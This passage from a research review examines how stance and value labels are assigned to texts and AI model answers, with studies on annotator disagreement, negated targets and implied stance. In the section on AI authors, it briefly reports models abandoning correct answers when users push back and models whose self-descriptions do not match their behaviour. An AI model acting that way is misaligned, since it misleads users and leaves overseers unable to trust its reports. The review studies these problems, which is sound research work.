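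Joseph and colleagues asked their annotators about the user, so the survey was a fair test of their labels, but it would be a poor test of labels meant to record what a text expresses. *ConStance* (2017), an earlier study of tweets about Clinton and Trump, treats stance as a stable property of the user. As the paper acknowledges, this means an annotator can correctly see no stance in a tweet and still be wrong about its author.

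Judging a person's stance allows different evidence from judging the stance of a single text. *Predicting User Stances from Target-Agnostic Information using Large Language Models* (2024) found that, given enough of a person's tweets, language models could predict the person's stance on a target that none of the tweets mentioned, about as well as from tweets that did mention it. Using that prediction to label one of the tweets that didn't mention the target would assign the tweet a stance it doesn't express.

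Research on emotion suggests that readers often miss what writers mean to convey. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 people label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts. Measured against the writers' own labels, other people's labels scored a macro F1 of about 0.3, and those of five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 0.40. The models generally agreed with one another more than the human annotators did, but still missed much of what the writers had marked. Choosing among 28 categories (27 emotions and "neutral") is harder than choosing among three stances, so the scores themselves can't be applied to stance detection.

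### What "neutral" can mean

In a survey, a neutral answer usually comes from someone who is undecided or has a mild opinion. Applied to a text, the label can cover much more. Take the value proposition "people should be free to criticise their government":

| Invented text | Why an annotator might choose "neutral" |
|---|---|
| I've heard both sides and I still can't decide. | The writer is undecided |
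| Parliament votes on the protest bill on Tuesday. | The text only reports a fact |
| Let people criticise ministers, but never in wartime. | The text supports and opposes the value |
| The bakery on our street has closed. | The text has nothing to do with the value |
| Well, that's one way to treat protesters. | The annotator can't tell |

Only the first writer resembles an undecided survey respondent. The codebook in *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) has a separate label for mixed stance, but its "none" label covers neutral speakers, factual statements and remarks on other subjects. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) cites a definition of "neither" as text that gives no information about the author's stance.

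*Zero-Shot Stance Detection* (2020), which introduced the VAST dataset, reports that crowdworkers produced only 350 neutral examples, so the researchers created most of the neutral items by pairing comments with unrelated topics. GPT-5.6's score on VAST therefore depends partly on how well it detects off-topic comments, which is easier than recognising balanced ones.

*The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) used a language model to label 798 Reddit posts about data centre construction. The model labelled 57% of them "none", 31% against and 12% in favour. The 57% figure does not show that most of the people posting were undecided about data centres.

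### Disagreement about values

People find it even harder to agree on which values a text expresses. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked 1,079 Americans to rate posts from X on Schwartz's 19 values. Each person scored 30 posts from 0 to 6 on how strongly they expressed each value. Although everyone had first completed a short training and passed a test, the average rank correlation between two people rating the same post was only 0.201.

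That figure exaggerates the disagreement somewhat. Most values score zero on most posts, so a difference of one point can rearrange a person's whole ranking. But the raters' comments show that they read some posts differently. One post described a football player who thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One rater thought it was about thanking the people who inspire us, and another thought it was about the player's success. Both readings are sensible, and neither rater had yet had to judge whether the post supports or opposes the value.

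For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and societal security, how strongly a rater held the value also helped predict whether they would see it in a post. GPT-4o's ratings, made without examples, had a correlation of 0.165 with those of individual raters, lower than the raters had with each other. Fine-tuning it on the 600 posts with the highest agreement raised the correlation to 0.294. Epstein and colleagues did not test any newer model.

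### One label or the whole spread

Researchers can publish all the labels a text received or settle on one. The choice depends largely on why the annotators disagreed. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate differences in interpretation from mistakes. They write the label that annotator i believes is right for item j as

μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij

where μ_j is the interpretation people share and δ_ij is this annotator's stable departure from it. The label the annotator actually gives also depends on how hard the item is, the annotator's general habits, and passing lapses such as tiredness. Someone who always counts insults as criticism of the government has a different interpretation. Someone who misses the word "not" has made a mistake.

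Chew and colleagues propose having annotators review one another's labels to find out whether disagreement comes mainly from hard items or from different interpretations. If reviewers mostly object to labels on the same few items, whoever assigned them, those items are hard and a single correct label may still make sense. If certain pairs of annotators keep approving each other's labels, the group probably contains several consistent interpretations. Chew and colleagues tried this on a dataset about logical inference, but they name stance as a task where individual interpretations are especially relevant.

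The main argument for keeping the spread of judgements is that a majority vote can hide a large minority. Suppose ten people read each of 100 texts, and for every text six answer "support" and four answer "oppose". A majority vote would label all 100 texts "support", even though 40% of the individual judgements were "oppose". The results from X also suggest that much of the disagreement about values is more than carelessness, because random slips would not become more predictable with information about the rater. When Epstein and colleagues gave the model each rater's answers to 25 calibration questions, the correlation between its predictions and that person's ratings rose from 0.294 to 0.334.

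Keeping the full spread of annotators' labels can also help in training. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that single labels make a model overconfident about ambiguous items. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which concerns arguments with an unstated part, majority voting tended to label the least explicit cases "none". A model trained on the full spread found 70.6% of the implicit arguments in the test set, compared with 60.8% for one trained on majority labels. The two models also had different training objectives, so the labels may not account for the whole gain.

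Some disagreements, however, have a right answer. The 2016 SemEval annotators labelled one tweet supporting Univision as against Trump and a similar one as neutral, apparently because only some of them knew about the feud between Trump and Univision. Keeping both labels would treat a lack of knowledge as a difference of opinion. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), the annotator with more experience in political science settled disagreements, which makes sense when the difficulty is a lack of background. Users of a classifier also often need one decision per text. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out that measures based on the spread of labels test whether a model matches the distribution of human labels, not whether its decisions are good.

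Dataset makers who keep each annotator's label can still compute a single label whenever they need one, but they can't recover the individual labels after discarding them. The spread in a language model's own labels is not yet a good substitute. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) summarises research which found that this spread only partly matches human disagreement.

### When the author is an AI model

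A researcher who doubts the label on a tweet can ask its author, but putting the same question to an AI model is much less informative. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with what the models did. Showing the models the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well, at 0.28. The models tested included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, and the frontier models were no better at predicting their own behaviour than the smaller ones.

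Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found that models' questionnaire answers were highly consistent but correlated on average only 0.09 with human ratings of the models' behaviour. Both studies concern traits such as caution and sycophancy, so they are indirect evidence about stances on values. Still, they give little reason to treat a model's description of its views as equivalent to a survey answer.

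The findings about readers also apply to people judging an AI model's answers. They will probably agree when an answer states a position outright and disagree when they have to infer one, and they can mistake a complaint about a policy's side effects for opposition to the policy. Changes of opinion over several months matter less than with survey respondents, because a given version of a model stays fixed, though its developer may replace it with a new one.

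A model's stance can change with the format of the question, just as people may say different things in a survey and on Twitter. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) showed politicians' posts to Gemma 3 12B, a model from 2025, and collected its stance through multiple-choice questions, a reply to the post, and a comment quoting it. Among the 1,460 cases they kept, where at least four of the five multiple-choice answers agreed, all three formats gave the same stance only 48.9% of the time. The researchers examined 30 disagreements by hand and found just three mistakes by the judge model, 22 answers that took a side weakly or with qualifications, and five refusals, all to multiple-choice questions.

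AI models may also give neutral answers because of their training, a cause that doesn't apply to human authors. Osman and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The share of neutral multiple-choice answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma and from zero to 11.4% for Llama. The researchers suggest that developers may have encouraged political neutrality. If so, a neutral answer may reflect a trained habit of not taking sides.

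## Whether the classifier takes the target into account

A classifier can match the human labels on most texts without using the target. If nearly everyone who writes angrily about a curfew opposes it, a classifier that has learned to label angry texts "oppose" will score well on texts about the curfew. It will probably also label their texts "oppose" when the target is the protest against the curfew, which the same writers support.

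The usual check is to train two classifiers on the same data, one that receives the text and the target, and a target-blind one that receives only the text. If the target-blind classifier scores about as well, success on that benchmark doesn't require the target, so a high score isn't evidence that a classifier uses it. The other classifier may still use the target but gain little from it on that data. To find out, someone has to change the target, keep the text the same, and see whether the label changes.

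### Tweets about company mergers

*tWT–WT* (Kaushal, Saha and Ganguly, 2021) made this comparison on six collections of tweets. The largest, WT–WT, comes from *Will-They-Won't-They* (Conforti, Berndt and colleagues, 2020) and has 51,284 tweets about five company mergers, four in American health care and one between Disney and 21st Century Fox. Finance experts labelled a tweet "support" if it said the merger would happen, "refute" if it expressed doubt, and "comment" or "unrelated" otherwise. A tweet warning that cancer patients will suffer if CVS buys Aetna is a "comment", because it doesn't predict whether the merger will happen. Stance here is closer to a forecast than to approval, so the results are only indirect evidence about values.

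In this data, a tweet's stance can depend on the target. For example, "Merger hopes for Aetna-Humana remain, Anthem-Cigna not so much" supports the Aetna-Humana merger and refutes the Anthem-Cigna one. But only about 2% of the tweets are labeled for more than one target.

Kaushal and colleagues fine-tuned BERT encoders on three of the four health mergers and tested them on the remaining one, holding out each merger in turn. The blind and target-aware classifiers both had an average macro F1 of 0.72. Random guessing scored 0.23 and a human expert about 0.74, though the blind classifier did slightly better than the expert on two of the four mergers.

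The blind classifier could do this because certain words indicate whether a merger is going ahead, whichever merger it is. "Approves" was typical of supporting tweets, and "block" appeared in 21.8% of refuting ones. These cues were less useful in another industry. When the researchers trained both classifiers on the health mergers and tested them on the Disney and Fox merger, the blind one scored 0.35 and the target-aware one 0.43.

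On the other five collections, the target made little difference to accuracy:

| Collection | Text only | Text and target | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2016 | 0.708 | 0.738 | 0.572 |
| Tweets about pairs of US candidates | 0.675 | 0.691 | 0.419 |
| RumourEval 2017 | 0.783 | 0.769 | 0.742 |
| RumourEval 2019 | 0.840 | 0.836 | 0.808 |
| Encryption debate | 0.916 | 0.907 | 0.863 |

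The encryption result is unsurprising, since every tweet in that collection has the same target. On SemEval, adding the target raised accuracy by three percentage points. The classifier that wasn't given the target probably still had some information about it, because a tweet's subject, out of the five, is often obvious from its text.

### Rebuilding the data so that the target matters

Kaushal and colleagues then rebuilt the merger collection. For every tweet that supported or refuted a merger, they added a copy with the target negated and the label reversed. They also paired tweets with mergers they were not about and labelled these pairs "unrelated". Finally, they added copies of some "comment" and "unrelated" items with the target negated but the label unchanged, so that a negated target would not always appear with "support" or "refute". The new collection has 111,596 tweet–target pairs.

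On this data, the blind classifier's macro F1 fell to about 0.26, close to random guessing. The target-aware classifier scored between 0.51 and 0.53, depending on how the average weights the mergers. TAN, an older system designed to take the target into account, also scored about 0.26.

The blind classifier was bound to fail, because the same tweet now appears with conflicting labels and the classifier can give only one label per tweet. The target-aware score of just over 0.5 is more informative, because it shows that an encoder can learn to use the target when doing so improves its accuracy on the training data.

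The classifier may have learned something quite simple, though. The negated targets are codes such as "NEG_CVS_AET" rather than English sentences, and the training data included such codes. A classifier could handle them by exchanging "support" and "refute" whenever the prefix appears. It could identify many of the swapped targets by checking whether the company names appear in the tweet. Neither method would help much with a sentence such as "nobody should have to put up with public criticism". The fall from 0.72 to about 0.51 also does not cleanly measure how much harder the new task is, because the researchers had to switch the target-aware classifier to a different version of BERT when the first proved unstable.

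Yuan, Zhao and Qin (2022), in *Debiasing Stance Detection Models with Counterfactual Reasoning and Adversarial Bias Learning*, report what happens when a classifier has not practised on altered targets. They trained BERT on the ordinary SemEval tweets and scored it with the SemEval average:

| Test set | Text only | Text and target |
|---|---|---|
| Original targets | 67.8 | 69.2 |
| Replaced targets | 32.0 | 47.1 |
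| Negated targets | 17.6 | 17.4 |

The target-aware classifier had a clear advantage when targets were replaced, but it still made basic mistakes. It labelled a tweet mocking Hillary Clinton's claims of transparency as "against" Clinton, but also as "against" the feminist movement and atheism.

The scores for negated targets are worse than guessing. Random answers score about 30 on the original test tweets, and would still do so if all the "favor" and "against" labels were swapped. A score of 17 suggests that the classifier usually kept the label for the original target, as if the negation were not there.

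Yuan and colleagues tried to correct this by adding a text-only branch to the classifier and subtracting its contribution from the final prediction. Their method raised the score on replaced targets to 56.9 but left the score on negated targets at 18.0. The best of the ten methods they tested reached only 25.4 on negated targets.

### Replies that are clear without the target

Some texts make their position clear on their own, so a high target-blind score isn't always a sign of bad data. Li and Scarton (2023), in *Can We Identify Stance Without Target Arguments?*, studied Twitter replies that supported, denied, queried or merely commented on a rumour. Two annotators read each reply without the tweet it answered and decided whether they needed that tweet to infer the stance. If an annotator claimed not to need it but chose the wrong stance, the researchers counted the reply as needing it.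 Agreement between the annotators was moderate (kappa = 0.565), so the division between replies that need the tweet and replies that don't is rough.

In the test set, 72% of denials were clear without the original tweet, often because they used phrases such as "Fake news" or "This is false". Only 13% of supporting replies were. The researchers then scored several classifiers on each group, using a measure that favours recall and gives extra weight to support and denial:

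| Classifier | All replies | Clear alone | Need the original tweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERTweet, reply only | 0.477 | 0.749 | 0.346 |
| Fine-tuned BERTweet, reply and original | 0.435 | 0.635 | 0.329 |
| Prompted LLaMA-based model, reply only | 0.256 | 0.319 | 0.227 |
| Prompted LLaMA-based model, reply and original | 0.419 | 0.685 | 0.318 |

BERTweet, an encoder trained on tweets, made little use of the original tweet when classifying replies. It did no better with the original tweet than without it, even on the replies that needed it. When Li and Scarton blanked out the original tweet, the version that takes it as input kept the same label for 70% of the denials that depended on it. When they substituted a tweet about another rumour, it kept the label for 83%. It changed its labels more often on supporting replies, but still kept 40% of them when the tweet was blanked out and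 54% when it was replaced.

The prompted model, an open system from 2023 with about 30 billion parameters, did improve when it received the original tweet. Among replies that needed that tweet, the gain came from denials, where the model's score rose from zero to 0.23, while its score on supporting replies fell from 0.39 to 0.33.

Li and Scarton got better results by training a target-aware classifier mainly on examples that a blind classifier gets wrong. They weighted each example by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the blind classifier assigns to the correct label. A reply of "This is false" with p = 0.95 would have a weight of 0.05, and an ambiguous reply with p = 0.2 would have a weight of 0.8. They then combined the two classifiers' predictions. This raised the score to 0.510 overall and to a still low 0.396 on the replies that need the original tweet.

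"This is false" always counts as a denial in this data because the target is always the rumour under discussion. A pipeline that scores AI models against a fixed value proposition cannot assume that a reply is aimed at that proposition. A model that replies "No, that would be wrong" is rejecting whatever the user asked about, which could be the value or its opposite.

### When the opinion is about something else

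SemEval's annotators also recorded whether each tweet expressed an opinion about the target or about something else. For example, "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup" praises Bush, but a reader can infer that the writer is against the target, Donald Trump. About a third of the tweets express an opinion about something other than the target.

Averaged across targets, Mohammad and colleagues' classifier scored 62.5 on tweets whose opinion was about the target and 37.9 on tweets whose opinion was about something else. Always giving each target's most common label would have scored 44.1 and 28.6. When all the targets are pooled, the classifier's lead on the second group shrinks, with 43.0 against 41.3 for the most common label. The annotators agreed on what the opinion was about only 68.9% of the time, so some tweets are probably in the wrong group.

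These cases are difficult because the text seldom explains how the thing it discusses relates to the target, so the classifier has to infer the connection. They are also much more common in text that opposes the target. In the SemEval data, 26.5% of tweets against a target express an opinion about something else, compared with 5.1% of tweets in favour. A classifier that misses such tweets will therefore miss more opposition than support.

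### How the target's wording changes the label

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), a study of how training changes the positions AI models take, uses the question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" The answer "Yes" supports the proposition in the question but opposes immigration. A judge told only to decide whether the answer is supportive could reasonably choose either label, because each is correct for its own target.

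| Target | Correct label for "Yes, we should stop all immigration" |
|---|---|
| We should stop immigration | support |
| We should not stop immigration | oppose |
| Immigration | oppose |
| Immigration should increase | oppose |
| Courts should handle asylum appeals faster | neutral |

Treating a model's stance on each question as its stance on the topic can hide a strong pattern. Suppose an AI model opposes immigration in all of its answers to 100 questions, 50 asking whether to stop immigration and 50 asking whether to allow more. A judge that labels each answer by the proposition in the question would label 50 as supporting and 50 as opposing. If these labels were added up as a score for immigration, the model would look evenly split. With "immigration" as the target, all 100 answers would count as opposed.

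A text can support one target and oppose another on the same topic. Mohammad and colleagues give the example of the tweet "The pregnant are more than walking incubators. They have rights too!", which favours legalising abortion and opposes the pro-life movement. *Can Large Language Models Address Open-Target Stance Detection?* (2024) describes models that had to name a text's target themselves. Where the human-assigned target was "permit to carry gun", GPT-4o produced "gun control", a closely related target that reverses the stance. GPT-3.5 produced the vaguer "guns", which preserved the stance. A pipeline that merges targets because their topics are similar could add opposite labels together.

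Negating a value proposition should switch the label between "support" and "oppose" and leave "neutral" unchanged. This holds only for an exact negation. "Immigration should increase" and "immigration should decrease" are opposites but not exact negations, because someone who is happy with the current level opposes both.

Broadening a proposition changes the correct label in some cases but not others. "People should be free to say anything they like" implies "people should be free to criticise their government", so a text that supports the broad proposition should count as supporting the narrow one, and a text that opposes the narrow one should count as opposing the broad one. Neither inference holds in reverse. If an essay defends harsh criticism of ministers but leaves open whether people should be free to spread lies about their neighbours, its correct label on the broad proposition is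 "neutral". A judge that copied the label from the narrow proposition would attribute an absolute view of free speech to everyone who defends political criticism.

A detailed prompt can remove much of the ambiguity about the target. The judge prompt in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* gives the policy's name, a description, and examples of support and opposition. It also instructs the judge not to count a text on a merely related topic as discussing the policy. Even with a detailed target, there can be some ambiguity about whether a text expresses a stance toward a person or toward what that person did. When Osman and colleagues examined disagreements between their methods of measuring an AI model's stance, they had annotators record whether each stance was mainly toward the target or toward an action.

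### Targets that were not in the training data

Developers can't collect labelled examples for every possible value, so a classifier often has to judge targets that were absent from its training data. Researchers call this cross-target stance detection. *Cross-Target Stance Detection* (Jamadi Khiabani and Zubiaga, 2024) compares two results from the 2016 SemEval competition. The best score was 67.8 on targets with labelled training tweets and 56.3 on Donald Trump, the one target without them. The two scores come from different tweets and different groups of competitors, so the new target may not explain the whole gap.

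The merger tweets allow a more direct comparison. Conforti and colleagues' best system scored an F1 of 77.4 when trained and tested on health mergers, but 40.2 when trained on health mergers and tested on Disney and Fox. In the other direction, the score fell from 75.4 to 35.3. Supporting and refuting tweets are rarer in the Disney and Fox data, which makes a high macro F1 harder to reach there, but that does not explain the fall in the other direction. Kaushal and colleagues' encoders also transferred well from one health merger to another but poorly to entertainment. A value classifier that works on a new proposition about press freedom may likewise fail on one about religious tradition.

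Yuan and colleagues also tested their SemEval classifiers on a new target, Trump. The classifier that didn't see the target scored 11.4, the target-aware one scored 28.1, and their own method scored 40.8. The first classifier's word cues were nearly useless for the new target, though they had brought it close to the target-aware classifier's score on the original five.

A target is "unseen" for a prompted model if the model has received no labelled examples for it, though its training data probably included a good deal about the subject. Li and colleagues used Chinese conversations covering 45 targets, some noun phrases and others full claims. GPT-5.6 scored a macro F1 of 78.0 on noun phrases and 70.7 on claims, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 76.2 and 70.1. All five prompted systems did worse on claims, by 6 to 12 points. The researchers suggest that claims are harder because they may contain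 negations or conditions. With only 45 targets, a few difficult claims could account for some of the difference, but the result is still a concern for value measurement because value propositions are claims.

### Do current language models respond to changes in the target?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested current judges by swapping and negating the targets while keeping the texts the same, then scoring the resulting labels, so the available evidence is indirect.

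The best evidence on swapped targets comes from the off-topic comments that make up most of VAST's neutral class. A classifier that ignored the target would often label these comments with the stance they take on their real subject. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 had an F1 of 82.1 on the neutral class and Claude Sonnet 5 had 77.9, so both must usually have detected the mismatch. Detecting that a comment is unrelated to its target is easier than telling two related targets apart.

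*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) gives more reason to doubt how models handle negation. It tested open and commercial models on pairs of questions that differed only in a negation. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it changed its answer to the negated one only 28.9% to 62.6% of the time, depending on the model. Otherwise, it repeated an answer that the negation had made wrong. These rates may not apply to stance judging, because the models had to answer from their own knowledge, whereas a judge chooses between fixed labels with the text in front of it. Still, the errors were common enough to make a test of negated propositions worthwhile.

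*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested how models label toxic messages when given a definition from a different dataset, for instance a definition of hate speech for messages from a video game. The models changed their labels to fit the wrong definition but reported about the same confidence as before. If stance judges behave the same way, a pipeline that accidentally sends the wrong target will get wrong labels with no drop in confidence to reveal the mistake. In the same study, definitions, examples and automatically improved prompts corrected only 34.8% of the errors that models made with the task name alone. The nine models tested, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, date from 2023 to early 2025.

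### Tests a pipeline owner can run

The owner of a pipeline can test the judge directly with a few hundred texts that already have human labels, including plenty of support and opposition. The judge labels each text with its real target and then again with an altered one, while the rest of the prompt stays the same. For the invented text "Ministers should learn to live with insults from the public", the correct labels would be:

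| Test | Target given to the judge | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | People should be free to criticise their government | support |
| Rewording | Citizens should be allowed to criticise those who govern them | support |
| Negation | People should not be free to criticise their government | oppose |
| Unrelated swap | Cities should build more cycle lanes | neutral |
| Related swap | Ministers should publish their tax returns | neutral |
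| Deletion | (none) | neutral |

The deletion test measures how often the judge reaches the same label from the text alone. Many texts make their subject obvious, so a high rate doesn't prove that the judge ignores the target when it has one. But a high rate does make a good score on those texts weak evidence that the judge uses the target.

The swap test examines the judge more directly. An owner can create unrelated swaps by shuffling targets among the texts, then reading the pairs and removing any that happen to fit. Related swaps are more demanding and need new human labels, since a text about insulting ministers could bear on several related values. They are also more useful, because real pipelines often score the same text against a list of similar values.

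For the negation test, the owner counts how many "support" and "oppose" labels reverse, how many stay the same and how many become "neutral". The harmless rewording serves as a control. If the judge changes 15% of its labels when the meaning stays the same, some of the reversals under negation probably come from instability too. It also helps to try several kinds of negation, such as "should not be free", "it is wrong to let people" and "nobody should be allowed", because a judge may handle "not" correctly and still miss the others.

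A small failure rate in the negation test can noticeably change a total score. Let S be the number of supporting texts minus the number of opposing ones. With a negated target, the correct score is −S. If the judge wrongly keeps the original label for a share r of the texts on each side and reverses the rest, the score will be

−S(1 − 2r)

Suppose 70 texts support a proposition and 30 oppose it, so that S is 40 for the proposition and −40 for its negation. If the judge misses the negation when classifying a fifth of the texts on each side, the measured score for the negation will be −24. If it misses the negation for half of them, the score will be zero, the same as for an evenly divided collection.

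## Stance that is implied and not stated

Writers often take a side without naming the target or stating an attitude toward it, which leaves the reader to infer the stance. In one tweet in the SemEval-2016 data, the writer says they will probably vote for "Monica Lewinsky's Ex-boyfriends Wife", meaning Hillary Clinton. Mohammad and colleagues found that about 28% of the tweets labelled for stance on Clinton contain neither "Hillary" nor "Clinton". About 67% of those labelled for stance on legalising abortion contain none of the words "abortion", "pro-life" and "pro-choice". Some tweets lost the target's name when the researchers deleted hashtags. But people can also easily discuss abortion without naming it, by writing about women's rights or the unborn, and they can discuss values just as easily without naming them.

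Implied stances are harder for classifiers. *Zero-Shot Stance Detection* counts 1,231 items in the VAST dataset that support or oppose a topic without containing the topic phrase. The paper's own classifier, an encoder from 2020, labelled 62.3% of these items correctly and 71.3% of the others. The others include all the neutral items, so the missing phrase may not explain the whole gap.

### Four steps from text to label

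Most readers would say that this invented text supports the value proposition "people should be free to criticise their government": "My grandmother printed leaflets against the generals in her kitchen. I named my daughter after her." But to reach that judgment, they have to infer a good deal that the text doesn't state.

| Step | What the reader adds | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Find the target | Printing leaflets against the generals is a way of criticising a government | Treating the text as a family story and answering "neutral" |
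| Supply background knowledge | The generals ran the country and punished their critics | Taking the leaflets for ordinary campaigning |
| Supply the missing premise | People name children after relatives they admire, and this writer admires the leaflets | Taking the name for a family custom |
| Decide the side | Admiring someone who defied a ban on criticism suggests support for free criticism | Seeing the word "against" and answering "oppose" |

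The unstated premise determines whether the text supports or opposes the proposition. If the second sentence were "We still don't speak of the shame she brought on us", the target and the background would be the same, but the text would oppose the proposition. Even with the original sentence, a strict annotator could reasonably choose "neutral", because the writer may admire resistance to those generals without believing that people should be free to criticise every government.

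*Zero-Shot Stance Detection* labels a passage from Fox News as against immigration. The passage welcomes a jury's verdict because it will remove "another violent criminal alien" from the community. To infer opposition to immigration, a reader has to assume that the writer considers the criminal typical of immigrants, which the word "another" suggests but doesn't state.

How much a judge should infer about unstated stance depends on the instructions the annotators were given. Mohammad and colleagues let their annotators infer support from praise for the target's allies, attacks on its opponents, or information that expressed no opinion. A judge told to count only outright statements would score badly on tweets labeled this way, even if it interpreted them correctly.

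### Measuring how much the reader must infer

Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, tested whether language models make different mistakes as stances become harder to infer. They had GPT-4o-mini rate each pair of text and target on seven kinds of difficulty, from 0 (easy) to 4 (hard). The grandmother text might get these ratings:

| Source of difficulty | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The target is hard to see | 4 | The text never mentions a freedom to criticise |
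| The text is about something else | 2 | It is a family story that bears on the target |
| The stance is indirect | 3 | Only the choice of name conveys approval |
| The reader needs background knowledge | 2 | The reader must know who the generals were |
| The reader needs the surrounding conversation | 1 | The text makes sense alone |
| The correct label is open to dispute | 1 | Most readers would choose "support" |
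| The tone doesn't match the stance | 0 | The tone is warm and the stance is supportive |

The Stance Inference Complexity Index (SICI) combines the ratings into a score from 0 to 1:

SICI = 0.65 × (mean rating / 4) + 0.35 × (highest rating / 4)

The mean here is 13/7, or about 1.86, and the highest rating is 4. The score is therefore 0.65 × 0.464 + 0.35 × 1, or about 0.65, compared with 0.46 from the mean alone. Niu and Zhang included the highest rating because a single severe obstacle can stop a reader.

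They then compared the index with GPT-4o-mini's labels for SemEval tweets, obtained with a plain prompt:

| SICI | Share labelled "against" | Share labelled "none" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.2 | 61.1% | 1.2% | 85.8% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 61.4% | 1.9% | 71.5% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 70.0% | 16.8% | 57.2% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 66.8% | 29.4% | 52.2% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 43.4% | 54.5% | 38.3% |
| 0.8–1.0 | 23.4% | 75.0% | 37.5% |

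Accuracy was only 42.3% between 0.4 and 0.5, so it did not fall steadily. The model labelled too many of the easier tweets "against", including 81.4% of those between 0.3 and 0.4. On the hardest tweets, its typical error was to answer "none" when the tweet took a side.

GPT-4o did much better in the middle of the range, with an accuracy of 70.3% between 0.4 and 0.5. But between 0.7 and 0.8 it answered "none" 84.3% of the time, even more often than GPT-4o-mini.

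These results may be unreliable because no human checked the difficulty ratings, and GPT-4o-mini, which produced them, was also one of the models tested. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 rated a sample of 200 items similarly (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.771), so the ratings aren't peculiar to GPT-4o-mini, but all three models could make the same errors.

The index also includes how disputable the correct label is. A model will miss disputable labels more often however well it reads, so including them in the index creates part of its link with accuracy. The visibility of the target doesn't have this problem, and it was strongly associated with accuracy on its own. Accuracy fell from 90.9% when the target was easiest to see to 60.7% when it was hardest.

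The index is much better at describing groups of texts than at predicting errors on single ones. Across 1,960 SemEval and VAST items that take a side, its correlation with correctness was −0.24 for individual items but −0.95 for groups of items with similar difficulty.

The published counts are also inconsistent. The rows of the SemEval breakdown add up to at least 1,667 tweets, but the test set has 1,249. The breakdown has 299 tweets at 0.7 or above, but the paper uses 187 elsewhere, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

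The models tested (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3) are old by late-2026 standards, and no similar breakdown appears to exist for a current frontier model. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues' test on Chinese conversations, where 620 of GPT-5.6's 655 errors and 609 of Claude Sonnet 5's 710 confused "neutral" with one of the two sides. These models seldom confused the two sides with each other, but had more trouble judging whether a text took a side at all. The counts combine neutral texts labeled as taking a side with texts that took a side but were labeled neutral, so they don't show how many of the errors were abstentions.

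### When "none" is the wrong answer

"None" is correct only when a text gives no evidence from which a reader with the relevant background could infer a stance. In Niu and Zhang's data, such answers were often wrong on SemEval and usually right on VAST.

The clearest comparison uses items with the worst possible ratings for both how visible the target is and how closely the text relates to it. On SemEval, the model labelled 85.8% of these items "none", and the human annotators labelled 50.2% that way. On VAST, the figures were 95.5% and 96.6%.

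The difference comes from how researchers built the datasets. Deleting the hashtags from SemEval's tweets often removed the target's name but left the opinion. For most of VAST's neutral items, researchers paired a comment with an unrelated topic and checked that it shared no words with the comment's own topics. If a text never mentions the target, that is a good reason to answer "none" on VAST but a poor one on SemEval.

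Pipelines that score values can resemble either dataset. When someone asks an AI model whether a journalist should go to prison for mocking a minister, the answer will almost certainly bear on free criticism, even if it never uses those words. But when a pipeline compares every article in a news archive with a long list of values, most of the pairs will be unrelated. A judge that returns "none" whenever the value isn't named could do well on the archive and badly on the AI model's answers. It could also skew the total by missing more opposition than support, because opposition is often more indirect.

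A pipeline owner can use two error rates to measure how well a judge detects implied stance. The abstention rate is the share of texts expressing a stance that the judge wrongly labels "none". The false attribution rate is the share of neutral texts that the judge assigns to a side. Accuracy alone can hide a change in either rate. For example, a prompt that tells the judge to look for implied stances may reduce abstentions but increase false attributions.

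### Fifteen methods on the hardest tweets

Niu and Zhang tried to improve the results on 187 SemEval tweets with a SICI of at least 0.7. Their list of 15 methods includes the plain prompt itself and one method they excluded because a formatting failure made its labels unreadable, which leaves 13 alternatives. None did better than the plain prompt. Some of the results were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
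| Plain prompt | 58.3% |
| Several answers to the same prompt, combined | 58.3% |
| Adding text from Wikipedia | 57.8% |
| Breaking the target into parts | 55.1% |
| Asking the model to review its answer | 50.8% |
| Adding labelled examples | 47.1% |
| Debate between several copies of the model | 47.1% |
| Debate between assigned "cultural camps" | 31.0% |

The small differences mean little, since the gap between the plain prompt and the Wikipedia version is only one answer out of 187 tweets. The failures of the debates are much larger. The debate between cultural camps produced 105 "favor" labels, although annotators had given that label to only five tweets.

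Even the best score is less impressive than it looks, because always answering "none" would have scored about 51%. Annotators had labelled 87 of the hard tweets "against" and five "favor", leaving 95 with no stance. The paper also reports that the model labelled 68 of the 87 opposing tweets "none". If that count comes from the plain prompt, the model correctly labelled at most 24 of the 92 tweets with a stance, and most of its correct answers were for tweets without one.

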